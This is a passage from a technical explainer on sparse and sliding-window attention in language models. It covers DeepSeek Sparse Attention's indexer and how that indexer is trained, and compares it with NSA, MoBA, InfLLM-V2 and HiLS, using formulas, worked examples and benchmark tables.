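- **Use full attention during decode.** The model processes the prompt with windows, but each token of the answer can attend to the whole prompt.
- **Keep some layers full**, typically every second one.
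- **Fine-tune with the window on.** The researchers trained a small set of added weights on about 16,000 long examples, which took 12 hours on eight chips. For the reasoning model, they used correct answers that the original model had written itself, so that it would keep its style of reasoning.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a 2,048-token window. The RULER task asks for several needles in a text of 128,000 tokens.

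| Remedies | LongMemEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, for comparison | 73.0 | 85.6 |
| None | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| First 10 tokens | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Full attention in decode | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| Every second layer full | 13.4 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| First 10 tokens + full decode | 38.2 | 1.0 |
| First 10 tokens + full decode + every second layer | 65.0 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuning + every second layer | 63.6 | 59.0 |
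| Fine-tuning + full decode + every second layer | 73.2 | 74.0 |

No single remedy scores above 19 percent on LongMemEval, because each leaves one of the two problems largely unsolved. Three remedies combined match the original score. On the harder RULER task, the same combination still scores 12 points below the original, a loss that testing only on LongMemEval would miss. No configuration in the table scores above 1 percent on that task without some full-attention layers.

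Full attention during decode helps reasoning models most because they write many tokens before they answer, and each token gives the model another chance to look something up in the prompt. With full attention in every second layer and during decode, but no fine-tuning, the reasoning model scored 59.2 on LongMemEval, while a version of Qwen3-4B that answers directly scored 34.8.

The remedies also undo much of the window's savings. Yu and colleagues measured speed with 128,000-token prompts and 512-token answers. After fine-tuning, a model with either remedy alone ran almost twice as fast as with full attention throughout. It scored 57.9 on LongMemEval with full attention during decode, and 63.6 with full attention in every second layer. With both remedies the score was 73.2, but the speed-up was only a little over 30 percent. Full attention during decode also requires the whole KV cache,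 so it saves no memory.

### Which layers should stay full?

In a hybrid trained from scratch, each layer learns its role with its own kind of attention. In a finished model, the layers already have different roles, so the choice of which ones keep full attention strongly affects quality. Yu and colleagues tested this with the first 10 tokens kept and full attention in decode. The model scored 65.0 on LongMemEval when the odd-numbered layers kept full attention, and 36.0 when the even-numbered ones did. Fine-tuning narrowed this gap, with scores of 73.2 and 66.0, but on RULER the fine-tuned versions scored 74.0 and 8.0. Long-range retrieval apparently depends on particular layers, and a short round of fine-tuning cannot move it to others.

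In *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure which layers benefit most from full attention. They used sliding windows in every layer and computed the model's loss on the answer tokens for 64 long prompts with known answers. Then they switched one layer at a time back to full attention and recorded how much the loss fell. The layers that reduced the loss most keep full attention. For the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, this took about 15 minutes on four chips.

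The model scored 64.6 on LongMemEval with nine full layers chosen this way, and with the first 10 tokens and full decode as before. Yu and colleagues got 54.2 with every fourth layer full, also nine layers, and 65.0 with 18 full layers. An older rule, which picks layers by how their attention is distributed, scored 38.2 with nine. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the method's lead over the regular pattern is probably real, but it is still well short of full attention's 73.0. The evidence comes from one model and one benchmark. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. The human authors confirmed that the results came from code that had actually run.

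The chosen layers were 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21 and 34, which follow no regular pattern. When Tang and colleagues repeated the measurement with prompts of 1,500 tokens, which fit inside the window, only three of the nine layers were chosen again. The measurement therefore seems to capture how much a layer contributes to using distant context rather than its general importance, and it needs long prompts to do so.

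## How does DeepSeek Sparse Attention choose what to read?

DSA selects tokens by content, unlike a sliding window. For each new token, a network called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) first appeared in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental model that DeepSeek made from the full-attention model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek-V3.2 has exactly the same architecture as V3.2-Exp. Z.ai, another Chinese company, also uses DSA in its GLM-5 models, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026).

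### The index score

The indexer computes the score of an earlier token s for the current token t with this formula:

I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, numbered j. The published configuration of *DeepSeek-V3.2* has 64 indexer heads, with 128 entries in each query and key. The parts of the formula are:

- q(t,j) is the query of head j, a vector that depends on the current token.
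- k(s) is the key of the earlier token. Each token has a single indexer key, which all 64 heads use.
- ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.
- w(t,j) is the weight of head j, a single number that depends on the current token. It can be negative, in which case a match in that head counts against the earlier token.

The indexer's queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention. However, the blog post *deepseek sparse attention*, which goes through DeepSeek's code, shows that the indexer builds its queries from a compressed query vector that the main attention has already computed.

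*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives speed as the reason for choosing ReLU. A softmax in each head would need an exponential for every token and a sum over the whole text, while ReLU only needs to check whether a number is negative. Some function of this kind is necessary, though. Without it, the formula would reduce to a single dot product:

Σⱼ w(t,j) · (q(t,j) · k(s)) = (Σⱼ w(t,j) · q(t,j)) · k(s)

The 64 heads would then do no more than one head could.

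The indexer also saves time by using 8-bit numbers. Low precision is enough because the scores are only used to rank the tokens. A rounding error affects the selection only if it moves a token across the cutoff between 2,048th and 2,049th place. Tokens near the cutoff have similar scores, so swapping two of them should do little harm.

Experiments with even lower precision support this. In *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers*, Dai, Quan and Taha (2026) stored the keys of trained indexers with 4 bits per entry, and perplexity changed by at most 0.05 with 2,048 selected tokens. In *SpotAttention*, Ahmad and Yun (2026) tested 4-bit keys in a similar selector and found no loss of accuracy beyond the margin of error. The indexer in DeepSeek's next generation of models also computes with 4-bit numbers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Rounding that indexer's scores from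 32 to 16 bits made the selection step twice as fast, and it still selected 99.7 percent of the same entries.

ReLU makes low precision easier to use. To store a vector in few bits, software divides it by a scale factor and rounds the result to small integers. Dai and colleagues point out that multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the chip can work with the integers and apply the scale factors afterwards. DeepSeek's code also rotates the queries and keys with a Hadamard transform before rounding, which makes the entries of each vector more even in size. Without rounding, the rotation would not change the dot products. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, left out the rotation and saw no effect on accuracy.

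Part of each indexer query and key encodes the token's position. The model rotates pairs of entries in that part by an angle proportional to the position, so the dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content. The indexer needs these entries in a different order from the main attention. DeepSeek's demonstration code supplied them in the wrong order until November 2025, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, and this may have made the model perform worse for anyone who used the code.

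### Selecting 2,048 tokens

Let S be the set of 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores. Each head of the main attention then computes its weights as usual, but with a softmax over S alone:

weight of token s = exp(aₛ) / Σᵣ exp(aᵣ), where r runs over the tokens in S

Here aₛ is the head's own score for token s, not the index score. Tokens outside S get a weight of zero. If there are 2,048 or fewer tokens to choose from, the model selects all of them, and DSA gives the same result as full attention. In a text of 128,000 tokens, each token attends to about 1.6 percent of the text.

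The index scores affect the attention weights only through this selection. The token in 2,048th place can still receive the largest weight if the main attention scores it highest. The indexer therefore doesn't need to rank the most relevant token first, as long as it selects it. DSA doesn't reserve places for the most recent tokens or for the attention sinks at the start of the text, so the indexer has to rank these highly enough for them to be selected.

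Every layer selects tokens with its own indexer. Dilbaz and colleagues compared the selections of neighbouring layers in DeepSeek-V3.2 on long government reports. Of all the tokens that either layer selected, both selected about 42 percent, so two neighbouring layers share roughly 1,200 of their 2,048 tokens. In GLM-5 the figure was 26 percent, or roughly 850 shared tokens.

The selection also changes from one token to the next. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (Levy, 2026) added small indexers to four Llama 3 models and recorded what they selected while generating text. On average, 55 percent of the tokens in a selection had not been in the previous one. Most of the selected tokens were recent, but some were spread throughout the text. Levy's indexers had only 4 heads and selected 64 to 256 tokens from texts of at most 1,500, so the numbers for DeepSeek-V3.2 may be quite different. But if its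 selections change at anything like this rate, the server can't predict which tokens it will need next. The server keeps the whole KV cache, along with a smaller cache for the indexer's keys.

### Why all heads share one selection

The main attention in DeepSeek-V3.2 has 128 heads in each layer. Different heads attend to different things, so ideally each would select its own tokens. But in DSA, all 128 heads read the same 2,048 tokens, because sharing them greatly reduces how much data the chip has to fetch.

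The saving depends on multi-head latent attention (MLA), whose compressed latent vectors a model can use in two ways. In multi-head mode, it unpacks each token's latent c into a key for every head by multiplying it by that head's matrix W. In multi-query mode, it transforms the query instead:

q · (W c) = (Wᵀ q) · c

Both sides give the same score, but on the right the model transforms one query per head, so every head can use the same latent directly. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus used multi-head mode for training and prefill and multi-query mode for decode. DeepSeek built DSA on multi-query mode so that the chip can fetch a selected latent once and use it for all 128 heads. For short prompts, however, DeepSeek found it faster to run prefill in multi-head mode and mask the tokens that the indexer had not selected.

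If each of the 128 heads selected its own 2,048 latents, the chip might have to fetch 128 × 2,048 = 262,144 latents for each new token in each layer. In a text of 131,072 tokens, that would be twice as many as full attention fetches, because full attention fetches each latent once and uses it for all heads.

The best shared selection would contain the tokens with the largest total attention weight across all heads. Dai and colleagues call this the oracle selection. A real model can't use it, because finding it requires computing the full attention that DSA is meant to avoid, but it shows how much is lost when all heads share one selection, even with a perfect indexer.

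An oracle selection that keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest average weight across the 128 heads never drops a token that gets more than 1/16 of any one head's weight. Even if the other 127 heads ignore that token, its average is above 1/16 ÷ 128 = 1/2,048. The averages for all tokens sum to one, so fewer than 2,048 tokens can be above that threshold, and the oracle keeps them all. A shared selection can still do harm when a head spreads its weight thinly over many thousands of tokens, because the oracle may then drop most of them.

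Some layers do spread their weight widely. Ahmad and Yun's selector varies how much each layer reads, adding parts of the text until they cover 90 percent of the predicted weight outside a few reserved blocks. With texts of 16,000 tokens, the early layers of three Qwen3 models read about 70 to 85 percent of the text, while the layers in the last third read only 5 to 15 percent. DSA has the same limit of 2,048 tokens in every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, Dai and colleagues had to keep full attention in the first two layers, even with the oracle selection. With full attention in those two layers, a trained indexer raised perplexity by 3 percent. But they didn't train Llama itself to work with fewer tokens, whereas DeepSeek did train its own model that way.

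### A worked example

Suppose the indexer has two heads, there are five earlier tokens to choose from, and k = 2. The current token's indexer queries are (1, 1) for head 1 and (−1, 2) for head 2, and the heads' weights are 1 and 0.5.

Token 4 has the indexer key (−2, 1). Its dot product with the query of head 1 is −2 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Its dot product with the query of head 2 is 2 + 2 = 4. The index score is therefore 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. The other scores follow in the same way:

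| Earlier token | Indexer key | Dot product, head 1 | Dot product, head 2 | Index score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | yes |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | no |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | −1 | 4 | 2.0 | no |
| 5 | (0, −1) | −1 | −2 | 0.0 | no |

Suppose the main attention also has two heads, A and B. Head A scores the five tokens 2, 3, 0, 1 and 0, and head B scores them 2, 1, 0, 2 and 0. With full attention, the softmax runs over all five tokens, while with DSA it runs over only tokens 1 and 2.

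| Earlier token | Head A, full attention | Head A, DSA | Head B, full attention | Head B, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

DSA changes head A only slightly, because tokens 1 and 2 had 85 percent of its weight under full attention. In head B they had only 52 percent, and DSA drops token 4, which was as important there as token 1.

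The full-attention weights of the five tokens, averaged over both heads, are 0.30, 0.38, 0.04, 0.23 and 0.04, so the indexer's choice of tokens 1 and 2 matches the oracle selection. Head B loses token 4 because the two heads give high weight to different tokens, and two places are too few to hold them all. With 2,048 places, a token with so much weight in one head would be selected if the indexer ranked the tokens correctly.

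### Training the indexer to imitate attention

A language model normally learns by gradient descent. Training software calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the model's prediction error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. This doesn't work for the indexer because of the top-k selection. In the example, token 4's index score could rise from 2.0 to 2.9 without affecting the output, because the model would still select tokens 1 and 2. Above 3.0, token 4 would replace token 1, and the output could jump. The gradient is zero everywhere except at such jumps, where it doesn't exist, so the training software can't use it to tell whether a higher score for token 4 would help.

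DeepSeek instead trains the indexer to imitate the main attention. For each token t, it adds up the attention weights that all 128 heads give to each earlier token and divides by the total. This gives a target distribution p that sums to one. A softmax turns the index scores into a second distribution, q. The indexer's loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, summed over all tokens t:

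D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) · log(p(s) / q(s))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In the example, p is (0.30, 0.38, 0.04, 0.23, 0.04) and q is (0.31, 0.51, 0.04, 0.11, 0.02), so the divergence is 0.08. The gradient for each index score is q − p. A training step therefore lowers the score of token 2, since 0.51 is above the target of 0.38, and raises the score of token 4.

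DeepSeek started from a base version of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus that could already handle 128,000 tokens, and trained it in two stages:

| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Main attention | full | 2,048 selected tokens |
| What DeepSeek trained | the indexer | the whole model |
| Steps | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Texts per step, each of 128K tokens | 16 | 480 |
| Total tokens | 2.1 billion | 943.7 billion |
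| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0000073 |

In stage one, the rest of the model stays frozen, so the indexer has a fixed target to imitate. Without this stage, switching on the selection would make the model read more or less random tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), which describes a similar method that selects blocks, gives this as the reason for its own warm-up. Selectors seem to learn a rough imitation quickly. When Ahmad and Yun trained theirs on seven frozen models, the loss came close to zero within about 200 steps.

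An indexer can fail on texts longer than those it was trained on. Dai and colleagues trained one for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a smaller model, on texts of 8,000 tokens, and it worked well at that length. At 16,000 tokens, with 512 selected, it found only 13 percent of the tokens with the highest attention weights, and perplexity rose more than tenfold. The main cause was the position encoding, which produced rotations that had not occurred in training. Rescaling the positions to the range used in training largely restored the selection. Ahmad and Yun saw no such failure when they went from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, but their selector kept half of the text, which leaves much more room for ranking errors.

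In stage two, the main model learns to work with the selected tokens. The prediction error trains only the main model, and the KL loss trains only the indexer. DeepSeek blocks the gradient of the KL loss at the indexer's input. Otherwise, the main model could reduce that loss by making its attention easier to imitate, even if its predictions got worse.

DeepSeek also kept DSA on during post-training, including reinforcement learning. The model therefore learned to reason with the same attention it uses when deployed, unlike the models in the previous section that had a window added without further training.

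### What imitation leaves out

The indexer learns to copy attention weights, but a large weight doesn't always mean a token is useful. A head's output also depends on the values, which the KL loss doesn't include. Attention sinks, for example, can have very large weights but add almost nothing to the output. Each layer's indexer also has its own target, so it can't adjust its selection when another layer has already retrieved the same fact.

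Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAS*, tested whether this matters by training selectors directly on the prediction error. They added the logarithm of each block's normalised selector score to the attention scores, so that small changes in the selector changed the output. In frozen Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, they compared these selectors with others of the same design that had learned by imitation. When the models could read 1,024 tokens, those using selectors trained on prediction error scored 6.0 to 7.7 points higher on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 10.6 to 15.5 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, even though these selectors captured less of the original attention weight.

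This is good evidence that imitation is not the best way to choose tokens when few selections are allowed. The difference is probably smaller for DSA. Li and colleagues selected blocks of 64 tokens, so their models could read only 16 blocks, and the advantage over imitation shrank as they allowed more. They also kept their models frozen, while DeepSeek trained the main model in stage two to use the indexer's selections well. That training can also improve the indexer indirectly. If the main model learns to give a selected token more weight because this improves its predictions, the indexer learns to rank similar tokens higher.

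But this feedback covers only the tokens that the indexer has selected. In stage two, the main attention computes no weights for the other tokens, so the KL loss compares the two distributions within the selected set. *LatentIndex* (2026) describes this step in a version of the recipe for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the worked example, tokens 1 and 2 each have an average weight of 0.5 under DSA, while a softmax over their index scores gives 0.38 and 0.62. The training step therefore raises token 1's score and lowers token 2's. Token 4 doesn't appear in the loss, although head B needs it.

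In stage two, the indexer can still improve its ranking of unselected tokens because it uses the same parameters to score every token. It can also learn to lower the scores of selected tokens that turn out to be useless, which makes room for others. But if it regularly misses a certain kind of token after stage one, nothing in stage two directly corrects this. The main model also keeps changing as it trains on 944 billion tokens, so what the indexer learned about the full attention pattern in stage one may become outdated.

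It is unclear whether this does damage in practice. Ahmad and Yun trained selectors only on the tokens they selected, with no initial stage on all tokens, and the models performed about as well as with full attention. The predicted weights were also closer to the real ones than when the loss covered all tokens. With a loss over all tokens, the selector for Qwen3-4B gave a single block 72 percent of the predicted weight outside the reserved blocks, compared with 34 percent when the loss covered only selected tokens. But these selectors chose half of each training text, so they rarely missed anything important. DSA selects 1.6 percent of a text of 128,000 tokens, so it is much more likely to miss a token that it should have chosen.

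The KL loss is also weakest near the cutoff that determines which tokens are selected. A token around 2,048th place has a target weight of at most about 1/2,048, so ranking it too low barely changes the loss. When Dilbaz and colleagues retrained indexers for a faster version of DSA, they added a second loss that rewards ranking the top 2,048 tokens in the correct order. Mistakes near the cutoff are harmless if those tokens hardly affect the output, but they can add up when an answer depends on small contributions from thousands of tokens.

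## How else can a model learn which parts of a text to read?

DSA trains its indexer to imitate full attention because top-k selection blocks the gradient of the prediction error. Some methods avoid this by also using the selection scores in the attention output, so the prediction error can train them. Others compute the scores from keys the model already has and don't train a selector. Most of these methods select blocks of neighbouring tokens.

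### Native Sparse Attention: learning through a summary

Researchers at DeepSeek proposed Native Sparse Attention (NSA) before DSA. As Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, describe it, each query uses three branches, and each branch has its own keys and values:

- **Compressed branch.** A small network turns every run of 32 tokens into one compressed entry. A new run starts every 16 tokens, so the runs overlap. The query attends to all compressed entries.
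- **Selected branch.** The query attends to the individual tokens in 16 blocks of 64 tokens.
- **Window branch.** The query attends to the latest 512 tokens.

The output is a weighted sum of the three results:

output = g₁ · compressed + g₂ · selected + g₃ · window

The gates g₁, g₂ and g₃ are numbers between 0 and 1 that another small network computes from the token's vector. In a text of 65,536 tokens, a query reads 4,096 compressed entries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, or 5,632 entries in all.

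The block scores come from the compressed branch. Five compressed entries overlap each block of 64 tokens. Three lie fully inside it and two lie half inside. The block's score is the sum of their attention weights, counting the three full ones twice. If the weights are 0.01, 0.05, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.02, the score is 0.01 + 2 × (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.04) + 0.02 = 0.61. Heads that share keys and values add up their scores and read the same blocks. The model always includes the first block and the two most recent ones, and uses the scores to choose the other 13.

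The top-k step still has no gradient. But the compressed weights also help produce the output, so the prediction error trains them, which improves the block scores. This training is indirect because it optimizes each compressed entry to be a useful summary, not to identify a block worth reading in full.

The window branch handles local text separately so that it doesn't dominate training. Local patterns are easier to learn, and without this branch the other two branches might never learn to use distant text. Qiao and colleagues saw a similar effect in hybrid models with long windows.

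Yuan and colleagues compared NSA with full attention by training a model with each from scratch. Each model has 27 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. They trained both on 270 billion tokens in texts of 8,000 tokens, then on texts of 32,000 tokens. LongBench, in the table, is a set of question-answering, summarising and coding tasks on long documents. AIME is an American mathematics contest, on which they tested the models after fine-tuning them on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

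| Test | Full attention | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine general tests | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| LongBench | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| AIME 2024, up to 8,192 tokens per answer | 4.6 | 12.1 |
| AIME 2024, up to 16,384 tokens per answer | 9.2 | 14.6 |

NSA did better on seven of the nine general tests. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because sparse attention filters out irrelevant text, but most of these prompts are short enough for a sparse method to read nearly all of them. NSA's extra keys, values and gates could explain the gain just as well. The LongBench result is more informative. NSA gained the most on a multi-hop task and did slightly worse on three of the ten tasks. AIME has 30 problems, so the scores in the last row correspond to averages of 2.8 and 4.4 problems solved.

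The full-attention model's LongBench score fell to 42.3 when it read only the 2,560 tokens with the highest true attention weights. NSA scored 46.9 while reading a similar number of entries, so its advantage comes from its design or training rather than from finding the tokens that full attention would weight most heavily.

Yuan and colleagues also tried imitation in a model with 3 billion parameters, training a block selector to match full attention's weights. The model's training loss was higher than with NSA. DeepSeek still chose imitation later for DSA. A likely reason is that DSA's indexer learned from a trained model, whose attention was already good and did not change during the first stage of the indexer's training.

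### MoBA and InfLLM-V2: no separate selector

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoBA*, present a simpler method from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. MoBA divides the text into equal blocks and scores each one with a single dot product:

score of block i = q · (average of the keys in block i)

A head reads the k blocks with the highest scores, which always include the block that contains the current token. Scoring the blocks adds no parameters, so a model can switch between MoBA and full attention at any point in training. The prediction error trains the queries and keys through the tokens the model reads, and the same queries and keys produce the block scores. But blocks the model doesn't select provide no gradient.

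Lu and colleagues trained pairs of models with 568 million to 2.1 billion parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens. The MoBA models read up to three blocks of 512 tokens, and their loss was within about 0.001 of the full-attention models' loss. On texts of 32,000 tokens, MoBA had a slightly higher loss on the last tokens at all five sizes, but the gap was smaller for larger models. A 1.5B model that used MoBA for 90 percent of its training and full attention for the rest almost matched one that used full attention throughout.

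The MoBA paper also describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was extended to a million tokens of context and converted to MoBA with 100 billion tokens of training. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, it scored 78.2, against 78.5 for a full-attention version with the same training. This was a mild test of sparsity, because the MoBA layers could read 12 blocks of 4,096 tokens, or 37.5 percent of the text, and the last three layers kept full attention. The model also used MoBA only for the prompt and switched to full attention to write its answers.

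Lu and colleagues used the full-attention layers because MoBA sometimes did worse in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually measures the prediction error only on the answer, and they suspect that too little of the gradient then reaches the prompt's tokens.

*InfLLM-V2* also uses average keys, but with smaller blocks. It averages keys over overlapping runs of 32 tokens, scores each run, and gives each block of 64 tokens the highest score among the runs around it. The model reads 96 blocks, or 6,144 tokens, including the first block and 32 recent ones. Sparse and full attention use the same keys and values, so the model can use full attention for short texts and sparse attention for long ones.

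The researchers tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained with full attention on 8 trillion tokens of short text. They adapted copies of it to texts of up to 32,000 tokens, training on 5 billion tokens for each kind of attention.

| Attention | RULER, 32K | Long reasoning | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.3 | 42.8 | 67.4 |
| NSA | 59.9 | 37.3 | 60.6 |
| InfLLM-V2, sparse | 82.6 | 42.7 | not tested |
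| InfLLM-V2, switched to full | 88.3 | 40.5 | 66.8 |

NSA did much worse here than in DeepSeek's own experiment. The existing model had not been trained with NSA's gates or its three sets of keys and values, and 5 billion tokens were apparently too few to learn them. This doesn't contradict the results of training from scratch, but it makes NSA a poor choice for converting an existing model with little additional training.

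InfLLM-V2 loses little on average on RULER, but it loses a lot on one of the harder needle tasks. It scored 62 on that task with sparse attention and 98 when switched to full attention, while the ordinary full-attention model scored 92. Since the same weights can do the task with full attention, the errors come from how the model selects which parts of the text to read.

### How an average key can hide an important token

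Suppose a text has three blocks of four tokens each, and a head can read only one block. The table gives the query's attention score for each token and each block's share of the total attention weight under full attention.

| Block | Token scores | Average score | Highest score | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 89% |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 6% |
| C | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 5% |

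The dot product with a block's average key equals the average of the token scores, so MoBA would select block B and miss the token with the highest score. Ranking blocks by their highest score would correctly put A first, but would put C above B although B has more weight. Averaging can hide a high score even more in larger blocks. In a block of 64 tokens, one score of 6 and 63 scores of 0 average to 0.09. A block in which every token scores 0.1 would rank higher, despite having less than a sixth of the weight.

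Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, work out how often such errors happen. They treat irrelevant keys as random vectors and compare a block of B tokens that contains one relevant token with a block that contains none. The expected difference between the two block scores shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but the random variation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√B. The ratio of signal to noise is:

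SNR = Δ · √(d / 2B)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and Δ is how much better the query matches the relevant token than an irrelevant one. With vectors of length one, a perfect match has Δ = 1. For d = 64 and B = 512, the SNR is 0.25, and a given irrelevant block outranks the right one about 40 percent of the time. With B = 128, the rate is still 31 percent. If that block contains four equally good matches, Δ is effectively 4, and the rate falls to about 2 percent. Selecting blocks by their average keys therefore depends on related tokens being close together.

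To encourage such clusters, they added a small filter that mixes each key with the keys just before it. They tested the filter and different block sizes in models with 340 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Half the layers used windows, and the other half used full attention or MoBA, which read one eighth of the text. The needle scores below are for texts of 8,000 tokens, the same length as the training texts.

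| Attention | Perplexity | Medium needle test | Hard needle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19.6 | 99 | 69 |
| Blocks of 512 | 20.9 | 41 | 30 |
| Blocks of 256 | 20.3 | 64 | 14 |
| Blocks of 128 | 19.7 | 92 | 25 |
| Blocks of 128, mixed keys | 19.5 | 99 | 67 |

Smaller blocks improved perplexity and scores on the medium test, as the formula predicts, and mixing the keys brought the results close to those of full attention. In a larger model with 1 billion parameters, the gap partly returned, with full attention scoring 92 on the hard test, against 67 for blocks of 128 and 84 with mixed keys. Xiao and colleagues conclude that MoBA matches or beats full attention, but their needle-test averages include texts longer than those in training, up to eight times as long, and full attention fails completely on these longer texts.

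### HiLS-Attention: putting the block scores into the output

In *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Tencent argues that earlier block methods summarize blocks too crudely to estimate a block's total attention weight. It also argues that these methods discard the block scores after selection, so training can't use the prediction error to improve the scores. The second criticism fits MoBA and InfLLM-V2 better than NSA, whose compressed branch does use the scores in its output.

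HiLS-Attention, their alternative, ends each block of 64 tokens with an extra landmark token. The landmark's query is a learned guess at what later queries will look for in the block. It attends to the block's keys, which gives weights p(j) that sum to one. From these, the model computes a summary key k′ and a number b′:

k′ = Σⱼ p(j) · k(j)

b′ = −Σⱼ p(j) · log p(j)

score of block = q · k′ / √d + b′

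The number b′ is the entropy of the weights. It is zero if one token has all the weight, and log 64 if all 64 tokens have the same weight. This corrects for many moderate matches adding up to a large total.

If the landmark's query gives the same token scores as the real query in the example above, almost all of block A's weight is on the first token. Its summary key scores 5.96 and the entropy adds 0.05, for a total of 6.01. Block B's summary key scores 2 and the entropy adds 1.39, for a total of 3.39. These totals equal the logarithms of the blocks' summed weights before normalisation, so the ranking is correct. If the landmark's query instead weighted all tokens equally, the summary would be the average key again, and B would outrank A. The accuracy of the ranking therefore depends on how well the landmark's query approximates the real one.

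HiLS then uses the scores a second time, to set the attention weights:

weight of a token = (its share within its block) × (its block's share)

The first factor comes from ordinary attention inside the block, and the second from the block scores. If block A gets 80 percent of the total weight and a token gets 99 percent of the weight within that block, the token's final weight is about 79 percent. Raising a block's score now changes the output smoothly, so the prediction error can train the landmark. Blocks that the model doesn't select still get no gradient, a limit that HiLS shares with the second stage of DSA's training.

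Hu and colleagues trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens. The sparse models read 2,048 selected tokens and a 512-token window. The variable-tracking task is the multi-hop task from RULER.

| Attention | Single needle, 8K | Variable tracking, 8K | Single needle, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 34 | 0 |
| Full, with HiLS's position encoding | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| NSA | 49 | 16 | 0 |
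| InfLLM-V2 | 77 | 25 | 0 |
| Blocks with the highest true weights | 100 | 23 | 46 |
| HiLS | 100 | 72 | 99 |

HiLS and full attention had almost the same perplexity at 8,000 tokens (4.94 and 4.96). HiLS still found 96 percent of single needles in texts of 4 million tokens, 512 times the training length. It tracked variables far better than a model that selected blocks by their true attention weights, which supports Li and colleagues' finding that imitating full attention is not the best way to select what to read.

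These results need some caution. Five percent of the training texts contained needle tasks, so the scores measure how well a practised skill carries over to longer texts. The scores also depend on position encoding. HiLS rotates only the parts of a key that complete a full turn within the training length, and with ordinary rotation its needle score fell to 0 at 16,000 tokens. The NSA baseline may also be weaker than the original, since Hu and colleagues describe NSA's summaries as averages, while Yuan and colleagues compute them with a trained network.

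In further tests, replacing the method's summaries with average keys, with everything else unchanged, lowered the variable-tracking score at 8,000 tokens from 72 to 29. Using the landmark's own key as the summary and leaving out the entropy correction lowered it only to 69, although needle accuracy at 512,000 tokens fell from 99 to 83. At ordinary lengths, most of the gain therefore comes from having a trained summary, not from the exact formula.

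In a larger experiment, Hu and colleagues converted Olmo 3 7B, an open hybrid with three window layers for each full layer. They replaced its full layers with HiLS layers, shortened its windows to 512 tokens, and trained it on 50 billion tokens in texts of 8,000 tokens each. A comparison model had the same windows and training but kept its full layers. HiLS averaged 43.4 on 11 general tests, against 43.2 for the comparison model, but scored 2.5 points lower on MMLU and 4.3 lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. On LongBench, HiLS scored 33.2, while the comparison model scored 28.0, or 31.7 with a standard method for stretching its position encoding. Part of this lead comes from testing both models on longer texts than they had trained on. HiLS has an advantage on such texts, but developers of a full-attention model would normally reduce it by training on long texts.

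### Two other ways to train the choice

A model can also learn to choose blocks of text by imitating full attention. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the text as a tree in which each node summarises the 16 entries below it. A query scores the nodes at the top, opens the 256 with the highest scores, scores the entries below them, and continues down to single tokens. It also attends to the summaries of the nodes it doesn't open, so no part of the text is ignored completely. A network makes the keys for these summaries. The researchers trained it to imitate full attention, then froze it while the rest of the model adapted.

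Converting Qwen3-4B to this method took only 0.62 billion tokens of training, in texts of 32,000 tokens. On RULER at a million tokens, the converted model scored 60.5 while reading 1.2 percent of the text. The best alternative, full attention with a different treatment of positions, scored 40.0. Each query scores only a limited number of nodes per level, so the work needed to select what it reads grows with the logarithm of the text's length, whereas DSA's indexer scores every earlier token.

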